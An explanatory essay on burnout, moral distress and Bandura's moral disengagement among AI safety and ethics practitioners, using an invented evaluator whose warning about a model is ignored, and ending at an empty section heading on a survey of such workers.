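# Burnout and moral disengagement among AI safety and ethics practitioners

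## AI safety and ethics jobs, and what burnout means

AI safety and ethics practitioners work to find, prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some deal with existing harm, such as a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. Others study how to prevent severe harm from more capable systems, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People in both groups report exhaustion, guilt and a suspicion that their work changes nothing. In everyday speech, people call all of this burnout. Psychologists use the word only for one kind of response to lasting stress at work and have other names for similar states. They also study moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for conduct that breaks their own standards, which they can do without being under any strain.

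### Who does this work

Responsible AI staff look for bias, privacy loss, misuse and similar harms in their company's products. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations. Technical researchers were the largest group, with 24 postings, followed by researchers from law, philosophy and the social sciences, with 14. The rest were data scientists who test models for fairness, engineers who build the testing tools, managers who bring the practices into product development, policy analysts, and directors who set strategy for the whole company. Together they produce test results, impact assessments, software, advice and some published papers. The employer pays for all of this work and expects the research to serve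 the company's needs.

Can they stop a release? The duties that Rismani and Moon list are to test, advise, translate between departments and persuade, and authority to halt a launch is not among them. Their one policy analyst spoke of having to be "brave" and to challenge the status quo "consistently over a long time", which sounds like the job of someone who must win arguments because they cannot give orders. (The postings are from North America and Europe and predate ChatGPT, so the mix of jobs has probably shifted since.)

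AI safety researchers in companies overlap with this group in their job descriptions. Some of the technical postings asked for work on safety and on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. But at the companies that build the largest models, safety researchers usually work in separate teams. The company pays them, often partly in shares, so they have a financial stake in the product they examine. They develop training methods and tests for dangerous abilities, and they write the risk reports that accompany new models. Several developers have published safety frameworks that use these tests to inform release decisions, but executives make those decisions.

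Charities also employ safety researchers, funded by grants from foundations and individual donors. These researchers publish papers, design tests and sometimes examine a company's model by agreement with the company. They can influence a model's release only through publicity and persuasion.

Government evaluators work for taxpayer-funded bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They test models, often before release and with the developer's consent, and report to the developer and to officials. Neither body had the legal power to block a release when it was founded.

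Small and medium-sized companies struggle to employ their own specialists, and Rismani and Moon note that some hire consultants or auditors when they need them. The client usually pays the auditor and receives a report, which is often confidential. An auditor can refuse to approve a system, but refusing only has an effect where a law, a customer or an investor requires approval, and it may lose the auditor the next contract.

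Red-teamers try to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its faults. Evaluators and auditors do this as part of their work, and developers also hire contractors only for this, by the hour or by the task. Red-teamers hand over a record of the prompts that worked and the harmful output they produced. A contractor may never learn whether anyone fixed the fault, and has no say in the system's release.

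In most of these jobs, one person is responsible for finding a problem and someone else decides what to do about it. A company can give a safety lead a formal veto, but can later revoke it.

### Burnout and how psychologists measure it

The term "burnout" originally described people working for a cause. Herbert Freudenberger coined it in 1974 after observing volunteers at aid organisations. *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) reports that he saw motivation die out especially when devotion to a cause failed to bring the results people wanted.

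Most researchers now use the psychologist Christina Maslach's conception of burnout. In *Understanding the burnout experience*, Maslach and Leiter (2016) define it as a prolonged response to chronic stress on the job, with three parts: overwhelming exhaustion, cynicism and detachment from the work, and a sense of ineffectiveness, also called reduced efficacy. The World Health Organization adopted nearly the same three parts for ICD-11, the eleventh edition of its classification of diseases (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019). ICD-11 attributes burnout to workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and applies the term only to work. It lists burnout in a chapter on reasons people seek health services and does not classify it as a medical condition.

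The standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, dates from 1981. Respondents rate how often statements such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work" apply to them, from never (0) to every day (6). They get separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and efficacy. In *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically* (2021), Maslach and Leiter warn against adding the scores together, because very different people can reach the same total. If efficacy is reversed to measure inefficacy, someone who is severely exhausted, slightly cynical and confident in her work might score 5, 1 and 0, while a colleague with mild trouble in all three areas might score 2, 2 and 2, which is also a total of 6.

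The two psychologists prefer profiles. Leiter and Maslach (2016), in *Latent burnout profiles*, looked for recurring patterns in two large datasets and found five:

- Burnout: bad scores on all three parts
- Overextended: exhaustion only
- Disengaged: cynicism only
- Ineffective: low efficacy only
- Engagement: good scores on all three

"Disengaged" here describes someone's relation to the job, not moral disengagement. Mind Garden, the inventory's publisher, explains the thresholds for high scores in *The Problem with Cut-Offs for the Maslach Burnout Inventory* (2018). A high score starts at 0.5 standard deviations above a comparison group's average for exhaustion, 1.25 for cynicism and 0.1 for efficacy.

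Marta, an invented evaluator on a company's safety team, spends two months testing a new model. She finds that it gives usable help with an attack on a water utility, and she writes a report recommending delay. Nobody replies, and the company releases the model on schedule. Suppose that in her comparison group exhaustion averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, cynicism 2.0 with the same standard deviation, and efficacy 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The boundaries are then 3.1, 3.5 and 4.6. In the last week of testing, Marta scores 4.2 on exhaustion, 1.5 on cynicism and 5.2 on efficacy. She is worn out and thinks she is doing good work, so she is Overextended. Three months after the release, she is rested and her exhaustion is down to 2.4. Her cynicism is 2.0, but her efficacy has dropped to 2.5, so she is now Ineffective. She doesn't have burnout in the full sense on either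 date, though she might well have told a friend both times that she did.

Maslach and Leiter estimate that 10 to 15 percent of employees have the full Burnout profile and around 30 percent have the Engagement profile, with the rest somewhere in between. Higher burnout figures often come from cruder scoring. Up to its third edition, the inventory's manual labelled the top third of a reference population "high". Some researchers then applied that label to the top third of their own sample and reported that a third of the sample was highly burned out. Mind Garden explains that the inventory's authors came to see the cut-offs as a mistake and removed them from the fourth edition in 2016 because they had no diagnostic validity. Interpreting any burnout percentage therefore requires checking how it was scored.

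Some researchers want to abandon the concept of burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld (2023), in *Examining the evidence base for burnout*, argue that Maslach described its three parts in a 1976 magazine article, before anyone had done systematic research, and then built a questionnaire around that description. Their stronger argument is that the symptoms of a syndrome should occur together, but exhaustion typically correlates more closely with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or reduced efficacy. They want the World Health Organization to delete its entry for burnout. Even if they are right that burnout is not a syndrome, the three scores still describe different complaints, and there is more reason to keep the scores separate if those complaints do not belong together.

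### Demands and resources

The job demands-resources model is the most common account of how working conditions lead to burnout. Bakker and colleagues define demands as the aspects of a job that require sustained effort and so strain the body or mind. Resources are the aspects that help people reach goals, reduce the demands or allow growth, such as control over their work, feedback and support from colleagues. Heavy demands lead to exhaustion, while resources increase motivation and weaken the effect of demands. *The job demands-resources model of burnout* (2001) reports a test on 374 workers in human services, industry and transport, in which demands were associated mainly with exhaustion and a lack of resources mainly with disengagement. Disengagement here means distancing oneself from the work and thinking badly of it.

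Under the model, the deadline and the stakes are demands on Marta, which fits her exhaustion in the last week of testing. The silence after her report takes away feedback and influence rather than adding hours, so the model predicts detachment, which a week's holiday should do little to relieve.

The evidence that job demands predict burnout is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from other occupations. Bakker and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 57 samples, with 37,324 people followed over time, which found that demands predicted later burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld cite a different pooled analysis, which found that job stressors were weak predictors. Lai, Wee and colleagues (2025) reviewed the consequences of burnout for the US National Academies in *Job Burnout*. Their first search returned overwhelmingly medical literature, so they ran a second for science and engineering alone, which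 yielded 35 articles worth reading in full.

### What else might be wrong with Marta

Depression would be the right word for an evaluator's low mood if it persisted outside work, so that she lost interest in her friends as well as her reports, slept badly on holiday, and felt no better in a new job. Maslach and Leiter make the same distinction, tying burnout to the job and depression to no particular setting. The two are harder to separate in data. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.80 between them, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Maslach and Leiter had objected to an earlier study with a similar figure, 0.77, because both of its questionnaires mostly asked about fatigue. In studies that used Maslach's inventory, they reported correlations between depression and exhaustion of 0.33 to 0.61, and much weaker ones between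 depression and efficacy, at −0.14 and −0.21. So a tired evaluator may well be depressed, but doubt about her usefulness alone is much weaker evidence of depression. The distinction matters because depression can lead to suicide and, as Bianchi and Schonfeld warn, a depressed person who is labelled burned out may never get treatment.

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for nurses who know the right thing to do but find that their institution makes it nearly impossible. Marta fits this definition if she is convinced that the model should not be released and the company's procedures leave her no way to act on that conviction. If she is torn about whether delay is right, she faces a dilemma, which Jameton deliberately kept separate. *The moral significance of moral distress* stresses that he regarded the distress as a symptom of moral failure in the institution.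 VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, propose a much wider definition that includes dilemmas and requires no institutional obstacle. Jameton's version is more useful for Marta's case because it identifies what would have to change. She could also have moral distress with excellent scores on all three parts of burnout.

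Moral injury is lasting harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest values. VanderWeele and colleagues distinguish it from moral distress by its persistence. A bad month after the release would not be enough, but the term begins to fit if, a year later, Marta is still ashamed of having stayed and can no longer believe that she or the people she worked for are decent. Work on risks poses a particular difficulty for an older definition that the paper quotes, which requires either inhumane acts that cause pain, suffering or death, or utter betrayal by a trusted authority. If nobody ever attacks the water utility, there is no victim, and only betrayal could meet that definition. VanderWeele and colleagues' own definition requires only that the experience shake her sense of what is good or right, so it could cover her without any attack.

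Moral injury is not a psychiatric diagnosis either. The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard group that campaigned for its recognition, announced that the American Psychiatric Association had widened a category in its diagnostic manual to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The group's headline uses the term moral injury, but the change broadened a category for problems that deserve a clinician's attention without counting as illness.

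Secondary trauma comes from exposure to distressing material, regardless of whether anyone reads the practitioner's report. Woodhams and Duran (2024), in *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, describe reactions almost identical to post-traumatic stress disorder in people who learned the distressing details of an event but did not live through it. Crime analysts and social media moderators can develop these reactions from material alone. *What Comes First, Job Burnout or Secondary Traumatic Stress* treats such indirect exposure as a necessary condition. Testing for attacks on water systems would not involve this exposure. Weeks of testing with records of child abuse or suicide could, and the signs of secondary trauma would be intrusive images and avoidance of whatever brings them back. Woodhams and Duran write about real crimes and injuries,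 however, while a red-teamer often reads fictional abuse generated by a model, which may not have the same effect.

### When the work seems to have no effect

Marta now says that her work makes no difference. This lowers her efficacy score on the inventory. A psychologist might read the statement as a sign of strain, but it might also be true.

The inventory cannot distinguish between these, because it records what people think of their own work. Studies of whether such opinions match performance have conflicting results. Bakker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the sense of accomplishment was the part of burnout most closely related to job performance, and that the link between burnout and performance was stronger when someone other than the worker did the rating. Bianchi and Schonfeld cite a review of 16 studies that found only tenuous links between burnout and objective performance.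 Neither result settles Marta's question, which is about what her job achieves rather than how well she does it. Her reports could change nothing even if she is an excellent tester and her manager agrees.

Marta can learn little from outcomes. If the company ships the model and a year passes without an attack, the danger may never have been real, nobody may have tried, or an engineer may have read the report after all and quietly added a filter. If the company had instead delayed the release and fixed the fault, and a year passed without an attack, she would see the same thing. A surgeon can compare how many patients live or die with other surgeons' numbers. An evaluator who prevents a disaster has no event to point to, and for the rarest and worst risks there is no record of past cases for estimating how many disasters to expect.

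Marta can find out whether anyone opened the report, whether the release date moved, and whether the fault is still there when she repeats the test. The answers give her some evidence of her influence over the company, but not of how much harm she averted. If her doubt lifts after a rest while the facts stay the same, it was probably at least partly a symptom of burnout. If it persists after the rest and she can name five reports that nobody answered, it looks more like a conclusion drawn from evidence.

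An evaluator who feels ineffective may be both burned out and right that her work has no effect, because having no effect is a plausible cause of burnout. Maslach and Leiter report a clear link between burnout and a lack of control over decisions that affect one's work, and they list a conflict between a worker's values and the organisation's as a further cause. The disappointing results of Freudenberger's volunteers were presumably real. For people with the Ineffective profile, Mind Garden suggests more recognition of their good work. That could do a great deal for an evaluator who underrates herself, but very little for one whose company doesn't require anyone to answer her report.

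## Moral disengagement: the eight mechanisms and how they are measured

Someone at Marta's company decided to release the model. That person may have read her report and may believe that nobody should help strangers attack a water supply, but may still feel fine about the decision. Albert Bandura developed the theory of moral disengagement to explain such cases without assuming that the person is cruel or has no conscience.

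### How self-blame restrains people

Bandura (1999) argues in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that people ordinarily monitor what they do, judge it against their own standards and the circumstances, and approve of or condemn themselves accordingly. Because they expect to condemn themselves for violating their standards, they mostly avoid doing so. An engineer who would despise herself for faking a safety test doesn't fake it, even if nobody would find out. Self-judgement can also push people to act. Bandura's example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who moved his aircraft into the line of fire to protect Vietnamese villagers from American soldiers during the My Lai massacre.

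But people don't always judge their own conduct. They can keep a standard and stop applying it to a particular act, so two engineers with identical principles may behave quite differently, and one engineer may be scrupulous about biased data but untroubled by a privacy leak. This separates moral disengagement from moral distress. If Marta is distressed, she is still applying her standards but cannot act on them.

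### The eight mechanisms

Bandura lists eight ways of switching off self-blame and groups them by what the person reinterprets: the conduct, their own part in it, its consequences, or the people it harms. He kept this grouping in *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002). The examples below are invented. Most are things Marta's colleagues might say or do about the release, but the dehumanisation example concerns a hiring tool.

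| What the person reinterprets | Mechanism | How it works | Invented illustration from AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy purpose | "Every month we wait, patients go without a better diagnosis." |
| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a harmless name | The release notes list help with the attack as "residual dual-use capability". |
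| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "Our competitor didn't test for this at all." |
| Their own part | Displacement of responsibility | Assigns the act to an authority | "The release committee signed it off. I only trained it." |
| Their own part | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over many people | Forty employees each approve one piece, and nobody approves the whole. |
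| The consequences | Distortion of consequences | Ignores, shrinks or disputes the harm | A director leaves Marta's report unopened until after the launch. |
| The people harmed | Dehumanisation | Strips them of human qualities | A developer refers to rejected job applicants as "noise in the tail". |
| The people harmed | Attribution of blame | Holds them, or circumstances, responsible | "A utility that never updates its software has itself to blame." |

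Any statement in the last column could be true. The competitor may have skipped the test, and the committee may have had the authority. Whether a statement is moral disengagement depends on whether it helps the speaker avoid self-censure, which the wording alone cannot show.

Bandura considers the mechanisms for reinterpreting conduct the most powerful set, because people who see a worthy purpose in what they do feel pride instead of guilt. An engineer who sees a rushed release as medical progress can feel good about the weekends she gave up for it. As evidence for the effect of euphemism, Bandura cites a 1975 experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when researchers gave aggression a sanitised label.

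Bandura bases his account of displacement of responsibility on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and told them that he took full responsibility. More people obeyed to the end when the authority was legitimate and nearby. Bandura warns that managers rarely accept responsibility so openly. They encourage harmful conduct indirectly and avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them. He also argues that the most useful functionaries have a strong sense of duty to their superiors but feel no accountability for the effects of their actions. So an engineer who meets every deadline and writes careful code may still be morally disengaged.

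Bandura and two colleagues tested diffusion and dehumanisation together in 1975. They had volunteers punish a group of problem-solvers for poor performance with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. Some volunteers set the punishment individually and others jointly. The researchers described the problem-solvers in humane, neutral or animal-like terms. Volunteers punished more harshly when they shared responsibility or when the group was described as animal-like, and much more harshly when both applied. Those who decided alone about people described humanely rejected punishment altogether and rarely made excuses.

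Distance from the victim also makes disengagement easier. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the victim's pain became easier to see and hear. Bandura adds that disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. Much AI work involves both distance from victims and a middle position in a hierarchy. A developer seldom meets the applicants a hiring tool rejects, and someone working on the risk of a future catastrophe has no victim to see. This makes it easier to feel nothing, but it isn't evidence that developers do.

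People usually become morally disengaged gradually. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped the condemned person's legs to the chair at 126 executions. The guard pointed out that he was not the executioner, and joked that the extra $35 was good money for "baby-sitting". At first he thought about the executions after he got home, but the thoughts went away and the work eventually became "just another job".

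Bandura also applies the theory to ordinary businesses, where decent people each contribute a little expertise to a harmful product. His tobacco example includes chemists, biotechnology researchers, advertisers and trade officials. A spokesman for American gun manufacturers told a reporter that the industry designed weapons for the good guys and could not control who ended up with them. He was right about the lack of control, and AI developers face the same difficulty with general-purpose models. But manufacturers can control how easily people who would misuse guns get them, which is why New York City's lawsuit, as Bandura reports it, concerned marketing and distribution.

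### Two questionnaires and what they predict

For *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) built a questionnaire of 32 statements, four for each mechanism, and gave it to 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The children marked how far they agreed with statements such as "It is alright to fight to protect your friends". The researchers added up the answers to get one score because a statistical search for separate groups of statements found only one common factor, which accounted for just 16.2 percent of the variation in the answers. Children with the same total could therefore be making quite different excuses.

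Among the older children, the score correlated at 0.45 with self-reported delinquency and at 0.27 with delinquency reported by their mothers. High scorers also expected to feel less guilt, though that correlation was weak, at −0.18. Delinquency correlated more strongly with reinterpreting the conduct (0.42) and blaming or dehumanising victims (0.39) than with distorting consequences (0.21) or obscuring responsibility (0.19). It is very uncertain whether adults in technology companies resemble these children, but if they do, someone who says "this is for the good of humanity" is more worrying than someone who says "it wasn't my decision".

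Few of those statements suit adults at work. In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) tested 74 candidate statements on 454 full-time employees and reduced them to a scale of eight, one per mechanism. They then tested whether scores predicted misconduct in four further samples. The outcomes were self-reported unethical behaviour, a decision to commit fraud, a self-serving decision in a management exercise, and supervisors' and coworkers' reports of employees' behaviour.

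The management exercise comes closest to a dilemma at an AI company. Students imagined that an unidentified subordinate had made a mistake costing $90,000. They could accept the blame and lose half their own bonus, or blame a team member, who would then lose half of theirs. Eleven percent blamed a team member. The students had completed the disengagement scale a month earlier, and each additional point on it multiplied the odds of that choice by 1.93, after controlling for their proneness to guilt and shame and their wish to look good.

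Among 141 employees, the score correlated at 0.47 with misconduct reported by supervisors and at 0.52 with misconduct reported by coworkers. Moore and colleagues combined the four samples, corrected for measurement error, and estimated an average correlation of 0.36 with unethical behaviour. They cautiously suggest that this makes moral disengagement the strongest personal predictor of such behaviour yet identified, ahead of Machiavellianism, a manipulative pursuit of self-interest, at 0.27. But the confidence intervals overlap, and a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to about 13 percent of the variation in conduct, so an employer who used the scale to sort job applicants would misjudge many of them.

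Supervisors and coworkers rated seven kinds of behaviour that an employer would want to stop, including falsifying receipts, taking property, leaking confidential information and making racial remarks. The list does not include releasing a dangerous model on the boss's instructions, and an engineer who did that might still get perfect ratings from supervisors and coworkers. The scale may well predict that kind of conduct too, but these results don't establish it.

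### A trait, or an excuse made afterwards?

Suppose that an employee pads his expense claims for a year, feels bad about it, and gradually persuades himself that large companies don't notice small sums. He then scores high on the moral disengagement scale, and coworkers who have noticed his receipts rate him as dishonest. The two measures agree, so a researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that he had always been prone to making such excuses, when in fact he started making them after he began padding his claims.

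The 1996 study by Bandura and colleagues did not test whether delinquency leads to moral disengagement. They compared their model, in which disengagement contributes to delinquency, with two others in which a general tendency to aggression had a larger causal role. On one standard index, where 1 is a perfect fit, their model scored 1.00 for delinquency and the others 0.71 and 0.80. Neither alternative had delinquency causing disengagement. They advise caution because they collected the data at one period, and they cite laboratory experiments as evidence for the direction of cause. But by their own account, the researchers in those experiments changed the conditions and observed the behaviour, and presumed that disengagement occurred in between without measuring it.

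Moore and colleagues can answer part of the objection. In the management exercise, students were scored a month before they made the choice, so they could not have adopted their views to excuse it. They might still have adopted them to excuse earlier choices. Moore and colleagues chose to study a general propensity, but they accept that situations can also trigger disengagement, and they cite a long-term study in which people's levels changed over time. Paciello et al. go further and treat disengagement as a temporary bypass of self-control, which they consider closer to Bandura's theory. Bandura supports this view in his 1999 paper, where he writes that people with the same standards behave differently under different circumstances.

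A person can have a general tendency toward moral disengagement and also disengage in a particular situation, but it is a mistake to measure the tendency and draw conclusions about the particular episode. A researcher could not use the director's answers to eight general statements about lying and stealing to work out what she was thinking when she left Marta's report unopened. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask staff about the risk of a specific release before anyone decided on it, then ask again afterwards to see whether those who went along with it had changed their minds.

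Dahl and Waltzer (2018), in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, raise the more basic objection that people often break one moral principle to keep another, even in hypothetical cases where they have no conduct of their own to excuse. Someone who thinks it acceptable to fight to protect a friend may have decided that protecting the friend matters more. An earlier questionnaire counted it as disengagement to agree that military force is justified when it prevents more suffering than it causes, a standard that would also count approving of the D-Day landings on those grounds.

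They add that people who make such choices often remain torn. In their research on moral dilemmas, adolescents and adults who judged it permissible to sacrifice one life to save five frequently expressed conflict about it. Bandura's quotations from unrepentant tobacco executives are weak evidence on this point, because people defending themselves in public have good reason to hide their doubts. The same caution applies to technology executives' public statements.

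Coworkers report more theft and more forged receipts by people who score high on these scales. That would be odd if high scorers were merely better at weighing principles, so the scores must reflect something besides careful moral reasoning. Dahl and Waltzer's objection is stronger when applied to individual answers. An AI developer who agrees that some risk is acceptable for a large medical benefit has expressed a moral view, and an observer who calls it disengagement because the view seems wrong hasn't shown that it is disengagement.

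### Burnout and moral disengagement in other occupations

A tired nurse who stops seeing her patients as people might score badly on both burnout and moral disengagement, partly because the questionnaires overlap. The version of Maslach's inventory for care workers measures depersonalisation, which includes treating patients as if they were objects, while the general version measures cynicism instead. Depersonalisation in this sense is very close to Bandura's dehumanisation. This overlap produces some correlation between the two scores, so a study of nurses would be more informative if it reported exhaustion separately.

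Research on nurses tends to study the link through stress and misconduct. In *"First, Do No Harm"* (2018), Roberta Fida and colleagues surveyed nurses about bullying and about aggression from people outside the staff. Nurses who had been targeted reported more health symptoms and more misbehaviour of their own, and the researchers included moral disengagement as a possible step between mistreatment and misbehaviour. Sadness was associated only with health symptoms, while anger and fear were also associated with misbehaviour. Health symptoms are not burnout, and a survey of this kind cannot establish what came first. But the results suggest that how nurses respond to strain may depend on whether it makes them angry or sad.

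The studies that introduced the two moral disengagement scales did not measure burnout, so their results on misconduct cannot show how burnout and moral disengagement are related. At least three causal orders remain plausible.

Exhaustion might lead to moral disengagement. Monitoring and judging one's own conduct takes effort, and a tester at the end of a twelve-hour day may accept the excuse that "the committee will catch it" because she is too tired to check whether it will. If this is right, exhaustion should rise before such excuses become more common, and adequate rest should make them less appealing.

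Disengagement might instead protect people from distress. The prison guard's account fits this order, since the thoughts he used to take home with him went away. Bandura's theory also predicts it, because people who don't blame themselves have less to be distressed about. If so, disengagement should be followed by less guilt and perhaps less exhaustion. But other people would be worse off if it also meant that nobody fixed the fault.

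Powerlessness might cause both burnout and moral disengagement. The job demands-resources model links a lack of control to detachment from work. A person without authority can also truthfully say that somebody else decides, which makes displacement of responsibility easy. Dialogue Review's *How unethical practice is normalized* describes a related cycle in organisations, in which employees worried about a practice keep quiet because objecting looks disloyal or futile, and their silence lets the practice become normal. If powerlessness does cause both problems, giving evaluators a real say over releases should reduce both, while rest alone should not.

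A one-time survey can't show whether moral disengagement contributes to burnout or protects against it. The two could rise together even if moral disengagement brings relief, because the most strained workers may be the most likely to make excuses, just as people in pain take more painkillers. To test these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same workers for months, recording their exhaustion, their moral disengagement and how much authority they had. Preferably, the study would include a change in authority that the workers did not choose.

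### "If careful people do not build this, careless people will"

Sam Altman made a version of this argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email later became public through their litigation. Anthropic argues in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, told the *New York Times* after leaving Google in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

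Hinton's excuse is weaker than the companies' argument. He claimed only that his absence would have made no difference. The companies claim that their presence makes things better, and for that they need five premises:

1. Somebody will build the system even if we don't.
2. Whoever builds it in our place will be less careful.
3. A developer's care makes a real difference to the harm.
4. Our taking part does not add more danger than our care removes.
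5. Nothing else we could do with the same people and money would reduce the danger more.

The first premise is often roughly true but doubtful when stated precisely. A rival may build the same system two years later, and two years could be enough to find a defence or pass a law. Believing the premise can also make it true. If five companies are each willing to stop provided the others do, but each is sure the others won't, all five will build and can cite one another as proof.

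The second requires a comparison in which every company has an interest in coming out ahead. Several may each believe they are the most careful developer, but at most one can be right. Outsiders can partly check this belief by comparing what companies test, what they publish, and how often they delay a release.

Marta's report bears on the third premise. Her company employs a skilled evaluator, which looks like care, but it released the model on schedule without answering her, so it is hard to see what that care achieved. A reputation for being careful, good intentions and a large safety team support this premise only if they change what the company does.

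A sincere person can most easily go wrong on the fourth premise, because the two effects oppose each other. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent if the careful company stays out. By sharing its tests and methods, the company would cut that to 7 percent if its rivals didn't change their behavior. If its arrival makes them rush, and that adds 4 percentage points, the total is 11 percent and the company has made things worse. If rushing adds only 2 points, the total is 9 percent and the company was right to join. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

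On the fifth premise, the people who would run a careful AI company could instead press for regulation, build defences, or study safety without training larger models. They may have good reasons for thinking that these would achieve less. But people have the most incentive to skip examining this premise, because the alternatives usually pay worse.

In Bandura's terms, the argument combines moral justification with advantageous comparison. It is uncomfortably similar in form to his description of how people come to accept violence. They judge that peaceful options won't work, then compare their own harmful acts with what their adversaries threaten and conclude that those acts will prevent more suffering than they cause. Bandura calls such calculations slippery, though he doesn't say they are always wrong, because the future is uncertain and because people who already prefer an option tend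 to exaggerate the threat that would justify it.

Even so, resembling a rationalisation does not make an argument wrong. Suppose an engineer hears the five premises from a recruiter, finds that they ease her nerves about a well-paid job, and never examines them. If all five happen to be true, her reason is sound, even though it also stops her from blaming herself. If the premises are false, a colleague might still examine them for months, accept them by an honest mistake, and remain uneasy every day. His reason would be unsound, but he would not be morally disengaged.

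Even a sound version of the argument can be misused later. The five premises, if true, support having a careful company at the frontier, but they don't support ignoring a particular report about a water utility. When the engineer answers Marta's finding with "better us than them", she uses a reason for taking part as a reason not to look into it, and every shortcut makes the second and third premises less true.

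Judging whether the argument is sound requires evidence about how long a withdrawal would delay rivals, whether they really take fewer precautions, and whether they speed up when a new competitor appears. Evidence on whether it silences a particular person's self-blame must come from her own beliefs and conduct. Did she believe the technology was inevitable before the job offer, or only afterwards? Can she name a development that would make her leave, and if it happens, does she leave or at least reconsider? Would she accept the same reasoning from an engineer at the company she considers careless?

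Her feelings are a less reliable guide. Dahl and Waltzer's work suggests that someone who has honestly weighed two principles will often still be troubled by the one she overrode. But she may hide it, and a calm person may have finished worrying years ago. Her response to bad news is easier to observe. If the argument is a real reason for her, she will consider a report like Marta's important because it concerns the care on which the argument depends, whereas she will want to dismiss the report if she uses the argument mainly to stay comfortable.

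Researchers could test for the bias directly by asking people who are about to apply to AI companies how likely it is that rivals would build the same system anyway. They could ask again a year later and compare those who got jobs with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. If only the new employees had become surer that rivals would build it, the job would be a likely cause. But the job might have taught them something true about the industry, so the researchers would also need questions with checkable answers, such as whether a named rival will release a comparable model by a certain date. Employees who had learned something should forecast those releases better than the applicants who missed out, while employees who had found an excuse should be more confident but no more accurate.

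## Surveys of strain among AI safety workers

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, and his team surveyed people who work on existential risk and other large global problems. He described the results that June in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in this kind of work. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said they had some experience of burnout, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and it included people who work on factory farming rather than AI.

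### Who answered and what they reported

Greenberg's team sought people working on very important problems that few others work on. These included existential risk, AI, animal welfare and building effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The number of people who answered each question varied from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, puts the sample at about 80 in her written summary. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

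They picked the difficulties they had experienced from a list. The median respondent picked six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor feelings (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
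| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Fifty-two percent of respondents said that such difficulties hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately. These ratings are self-reported, and people who feel guilty about resting may well underestimate how much they get done.

Very few respondents seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Rodriguez found it odd that so many people had thought of leaving without being depressed or anxious. Greenberg replied, correctly, that those two disorders cover only part of what people can struggle with. This fits the table, in which trouble switching off ranks first.

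The burnout figure is harder to interpret. Burnout was one item on the list, and Greenberg said that people use the word for anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. "Some experience" of it could also include a bad month several years ago. Marta would probably have ticked the box both in her last week of testing and three months after the release, without having the full Burnout profile on either date. Maslach and Leiter estimate that 10 to 15 percent of employees have that profile, but the 59 percent measures something broader, so the two figures don't show that burnout is four or five times as common in this work.

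The survey provides even less information about reduced efficacy. People with impostor feelings think that their job matters and that they are bad at it, whereas Marta thinks she is good at hers and that nobody acts on what she finds. Hopelessness is closer to Marta's complaint, but Greenberg's team combined it with depression in one item because the two often occur together. The 29 percent may therefore include people who calmly believe their cause is lost as well as people who need medical help.

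One question was also biased towards negative answers. It asked how difficult the work had been for respondents' mental health, on a scale that started at zero, so they couldn't report that the work had helped. A couple of people complained about this, and others wrote that their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem. If someone's dread lifted when she took the job but she now lies awake thinking about it, the table would show only that she can't switch off.

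### How far 80 answers can be trusted

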